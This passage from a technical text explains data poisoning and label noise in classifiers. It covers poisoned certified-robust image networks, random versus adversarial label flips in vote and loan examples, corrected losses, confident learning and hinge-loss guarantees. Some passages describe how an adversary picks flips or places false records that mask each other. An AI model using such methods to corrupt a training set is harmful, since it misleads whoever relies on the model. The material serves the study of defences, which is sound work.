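They first analysed a threshold on a single feature, fitted by least squares to two classes of equal size. This method puts the threshold at the average of all the training values. If defaulters earn 20,000 on average and repayers 60,000, the threshold is 40,000. Lowering every defaulter's recorded income by 2,000 moves the threshold down to 39,000, so each real defaulter is 1,000 closer to being classed as a repayer. Lowering a tenth of those incomes by 20,000 each has the same effect. The damage therefore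 depends on how much the false records were changed as well as how many there are.

Mehra and colleagues then tested neural networks, targeting the digit 8 in MNIST and ships in CIFAR-10. They trained the networks in three ways designed to give large certified distances: with noisy images, with a method that maximises the distance directly (MACER), and with adversarial examples (SmoothAdv). The table shows results for σ = 0.25. Misclassified images count as having a certified distance of zero.

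| Training | Dataset | Average certified distance, clean data | Average certified distance, poisoned data | Correct answers, clean data | Correct answers, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | MNIST | 0.90 | 0.33 | 99% | 72% |
| Noisy images | CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 86% | 27% |
| MACER | MNIST | 0.92 | 0.43 | 100% | 80% |
| MACER | CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 84% | 72% |
| SmoothAdv | MNIST | 0.90 | 0.67 | 99% | 93% |
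| SmoothAdv | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 79% | 56% |

Across all the noise levels tested, the average certified distance for the target class fell by 25 to 89 per cent. The certificates remained valid, but the models were easier to fool. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy images, an attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 1.75 before the poisoning and 0.13 after it. The true average input margin should therefore have been roughly between 0.52 and 1.75 before, and between 0.06 and 0.13 after, although the two tests used different samples of images.

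Training networks to withstand altered inputs protected them against one older kind of poisoning. Poisoned images designed against ordinary training lowered an ordinary network's accuracy on the target class in CIFAR-10 from 93 per cent to less than 1 per cent, but lowered the robustly trained networks' accuracy by less than five percentage points. The protection failed only when Mehra and colleagues designed the poison against robust training.

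Random label errors also seem to reduce input margins. Mouton gave wrong labels to 20 per cent of the training images in MNIST and 10 per cent in CIFAR-10, then trained networks of different sizes until they fitted almost every label. The mislabelled images had smaller input margins than the correctly labelled ones. The correctly labelled images also had much smaller margins than in networks trained on clean data.

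Replacing the same shares of images with random noise, while keeping their labels, had much less effect on the margins of the remaining images, especially in large networks. The noise images are unlike any real image, so the network can fit them without moving the boundaries near real ones. A real image with a wrong label is close to images with a different label, so the network has to fit a boundary between them.

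This can't be the whole explanation, because the distance to the nearest image with a different label, which sets an upper limit on an image's margin, accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation in margins on MNIST and 11 per cent on CIFAR-10. Mouton concludes that cleaning the training labels would be a useful first step towards making networks more robust to adversarial examples. The experiments used two simple image collections and networks trained without the usual precautions against fitting label errors, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

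### Labels that flip by chance

Mouton's wrong labels were random, which is the standard assumption in work on noisy labels. In the model that Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988, each label flips independently with the same probability σ, which is below one half. (This σ is a probability, not the amount of noise in an image.) If a votes favour the winner and b the runner-up, the expected lead after the flips is

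(1 − 2σ)(a − b).

Suppose a vote has 600 repayments and 400 defaults, and each label is flipped at random with a probability of 20 per cent. About 200 labels change. On average, 120 repayments become defaults and 80 defaults become repayments, so repayments still lead by 560 to 440, but their lead falls from 200 to 120. An adversary who chooses which labels to flip needs only 100 to produce a tie.

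| What happens to the labels | Labels flipped | Vote afterwards | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 600 to 400 | 200 |
| Each flips with probability 20% | about 200 | about 560 to 440 | about 120 |
| An adversary flips 100 repayments | 100 | 500 to 500 | 0 |
| Each repayment flips with probability 20%, defaults never do | about 120 | about 480 to 520 | about −40 |

The last row shows that errors can reverse a vote even without an adversary. If clerks sometimes record late repayments as defaults but never make the opposite mistake, their errors don't cancel out. Random noise is relatively harmless here only when it affects both answers equally.

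Random errors also cancel reliably only when there are many votes. With 1,000 votes and a flip rate of 20 per cent in both directions, the lead has a standard deviation of about 25, so the chance of a tie or a reversal is roughly one in a million. With the original six-to-four vote, that chance is 46 per cent.

Random flips reduce the answer's tolerance even when they leave the answer unchanged. The 600-to-400 vote tolerates 199 added false defaults before the flips but only about 119 after them. This may help explain why random label errors in Yang and Yu's X-ray experiment hardly affected accuracy but greatly reduced the number of relabelled images needed to change a prediction.

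### Learning from noisy labels

The same calculation applies to the similarity classifier of van Rooyen and colleagues, which averages the labels of past cases, weighted by their similarity to the new one. Flipping each label at random with probability σ multiplies the classifier's expected score by 1 − 2σ. At a flip rate of 20 per cent, a score of 0.12 becomes 0.072, which is still positive, so the prediction stays the same. With enough data, random flips therefore don't change the classifier's predictions at any rate below one half.

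Other common methods have no such guarantee. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio constructed an example with three distinct points on which a large family of standard training methods does no better than guessing when labels are randomly flipped, however rarely. The family includes logistic regression and support vector machines, which separate two classes by a wide gap.

If the flip rate is known, a corrected loss can remove the noise's average effect. Let ℓ(y) be the model's loss on a case if its label is y, and ℓ(−y) the loss if it is the opposite label. The method that Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues proposed replaces ℓ(y) with

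((1 − σ)ℓ(y) − σℓ(−y)) / (1 − 2σ).

Suppose a prediction has a loss of 0.1 on the true label and 2 on the false one. With σ = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.53 if the recorded label is true and 2.63 if it is false. The average, 0.8 × (−0.53) + 0.2 × 2.63, is 0.1, the same as the loss on the true label. Training on many noisy cases with the corrected loss therefore aims for the same model as training on clean ones.

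The similarity classifier doesn't need the correction. It minimises the loss 1 − yv, where v is the model's score. The correction changes this loss to 1 − yv/(1 − 2σ), which only rescales the score and leaves its sign the same. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that this is essentially the only convex loss with that property.

The main difficulty with corrected losses is that the flip rate is usually unknown. When several people label each case, methods such as Dawid and Skene's can estimate the rate from the labelers' disagreements. But the correction can't undo flips that an adversary chose. If the adversary has tied the vote at 500 each, correcting for any flip rate still gives 500 each.

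Sample selection identifies labels that are probably false instead of correcting for the average effect of false labels. Networks tend to learn patterns that many records share before they memorise exceptions, so a high loss early in training suggests a wrong label. In co-teaching, a well-known version that Bo Han and colleagues published in 2018, two networks train together. Each network selects the records with the lowest loss from each batch, and the other network learns only from those records. Because the two networks make somewhat different mistakes, each can filter out some of the other's errors.

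Confident learning, a method from Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, looks for label errors by comparing each label with a prediction from a model that was not trained on that record.

1. Divide the data into parts, and predict each part with a model trained on the others.
2. For each answer, average the predicted probability of that answer over all the records labelled with it.
3. Flag a record if its predicted probability for a different answer reaches that answer's average.
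4. Remove the suspicious records and train again.

For example, suppose records labelled "defaulted" have an average predicted probability of default of 70 per cent. The method then flags a record labelled "repaid" whose predicted probability of default is 85 per cent. It also uses the number of flagged records to estimate how often each label has replaced another.

These checks work because most records contradict a random error, but an adversary can choose errors that few or no records contradict. For the first of the two lenders with thresholds, a false default at 59,000 fits a threshold perfectly, so it has no loss after training. Training without that record would reveal the error, because the other records put the threshold at 40,000. But two such records in different parts of the data would each make the other look correct, just as large loans can mask each other's influence.

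The second lender could easily find 150 false defaults at an income of 41,000, because they contradict 200 true repayments. But those records would not have changed the applicant's prediction anyway, so in this example the checks work best where the prediction is least vulnerable.

### Hinge loss and chosen errors

Some methods for noisy data do have guarantees against deliberately chosen errors. The best-known results concern hinge loss, which support vector machines use. Like the loss in Steinhardt and colleagues' limit, hinge loss is zero only for records that the model classifies correctly by a sufficient margin.

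*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Jie Shen, 2024) recounts an old result about learners that must work for every possible distribution of data. No such learner can guarantee an error rate of ε if arbitrary false records make up more than ε/(1 + ε) of the data. Guaranteeing an error rate of 1 per cent therefore requires that less than 1 per cent of the records be false.

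*On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) shows that hinge loss can do better if the true data meet two conditions. Both apply to feature values scaled so that no record is more than one unit from the origin. First, a flat boundary must separate the true classes with a gap of at least γ on each side. Second, the true records must be dense enough that a thin slice through the data around a true record, cut in any direction, almost always contains at least a share ρ of the true records.

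The proof compares the pulls that different records exert on the model during training. If the model misclassified a true case, it would also misclassify, or only narrowly get right, the many true records in the same slice. Each of these would pull the model towards the correct boundary with a force of at least γ. At the end of training, the pulls must balance, so the false records would have to pull equally hard in the other direction. The guarantee holds if they can't, which is certain when

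(1 − η)ργn > 2 × (the greatest combined pull of the false records),

where n is the total number of records and η is the share of them that is false.

An arbitrary false record can have a pull of one, and an adversary can make all the false records pull in the same direction, so their combined pull is at most ηn. If γ is 0.1 and ρ is one half, the condition holds for η up to about 2.4 per cent, so a file of 10,000 records can include 243 false ones. If γ is only 0.01, the limit falls to about 0.25 per cent, or 24 records.

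An adversary who can change only the labels does much less damage. The features remain genuine, and when their number, d, is large, the records point in many different directions, so their pulls largely cancel. The combined pull is only about 1/√d of what it would be if they all pointed the same way. Talwar proves that if the gap is a sufficiently large multiple of 1/√d and the data form a few bell-shaped or similar clouds, training with hinge loss loses almost no accuracy when an adversary flips a fixed share of the labels. Random flips are slightly easier to withstand.

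In the plain vote, relabelling a record did twice as much damage as adding one. For hinge loss with many features, false labels alone do less damage than invented records, because invented records can all pull in the same direction. Talwar's guarantee doesn't conflict with Long and Servedio's example, because data with only three distinct points can violate its conditions.

Talwar's argument applies to any single case with enough true records in its slice, so it comes closer to a certificate for one prediction than most results about average accuracy do. The density condition needs to hold only in the direction the trained model uses, and an analyst with some clean data could check that. But the gap and the share of false records are still assumptions about data the analyst can't fully see.

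Shen's method gives suspicious records less weight before training. It chooses weights that limit how far the data can spread in any direction, so false records cannot combine to pull strongly on the result. The share of arbitrary false records it tolerates no longer shrinks as the gap narrows or the required accuracy rises, although the gap must still be a large enough multiple of 1/√d.

The proven share is only 2⁻³², or about one record in 4.3 billion. Shen made little effort to improve this figure, but says that the approach can't get close to one half. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2025) proves a similar result for rules that depend on only a few of the features, with a limit of 2⁻²⁸, or one in 268 million. Zeng and Shen say that more careful calculation could raise the limit to 2⁻⁹/k², where k is the number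 of clouds in the data, which would be about one record in 2,000 with two clouds. Their method also needs far less data when most features are irrelevant. For now, these results show that tolerating a fixed share is possible in principle, and Talwar's condition gives more useful numbers when the gap is wide.

The table compares what each approach covers.

| Approach | What changes | Who or what chooses the errors | What it measures | What it guarantees |
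|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for false records | Training data | An adversary who may know the new case | Number of changed records | The prediction stays the same |
| Certificates for adversarial examples | The new case | An adversary who may know the model | Distance from the original input | The fixed model's prediction stays the same |
| Corrected losses | Training labels | Chance, at a known rate | Share of flipped labels | With enough data, training has the same aim as on clean labels |
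| Sample selection and confident learning | Training labels | Usually chance | How suspicious each record looks | Nothing about a single prediction under chosen errors |
| Hinge loss on dense data with a wide gap | Training records or labels | An adversary | Share of false records | Correct answers on nearly all true cases |
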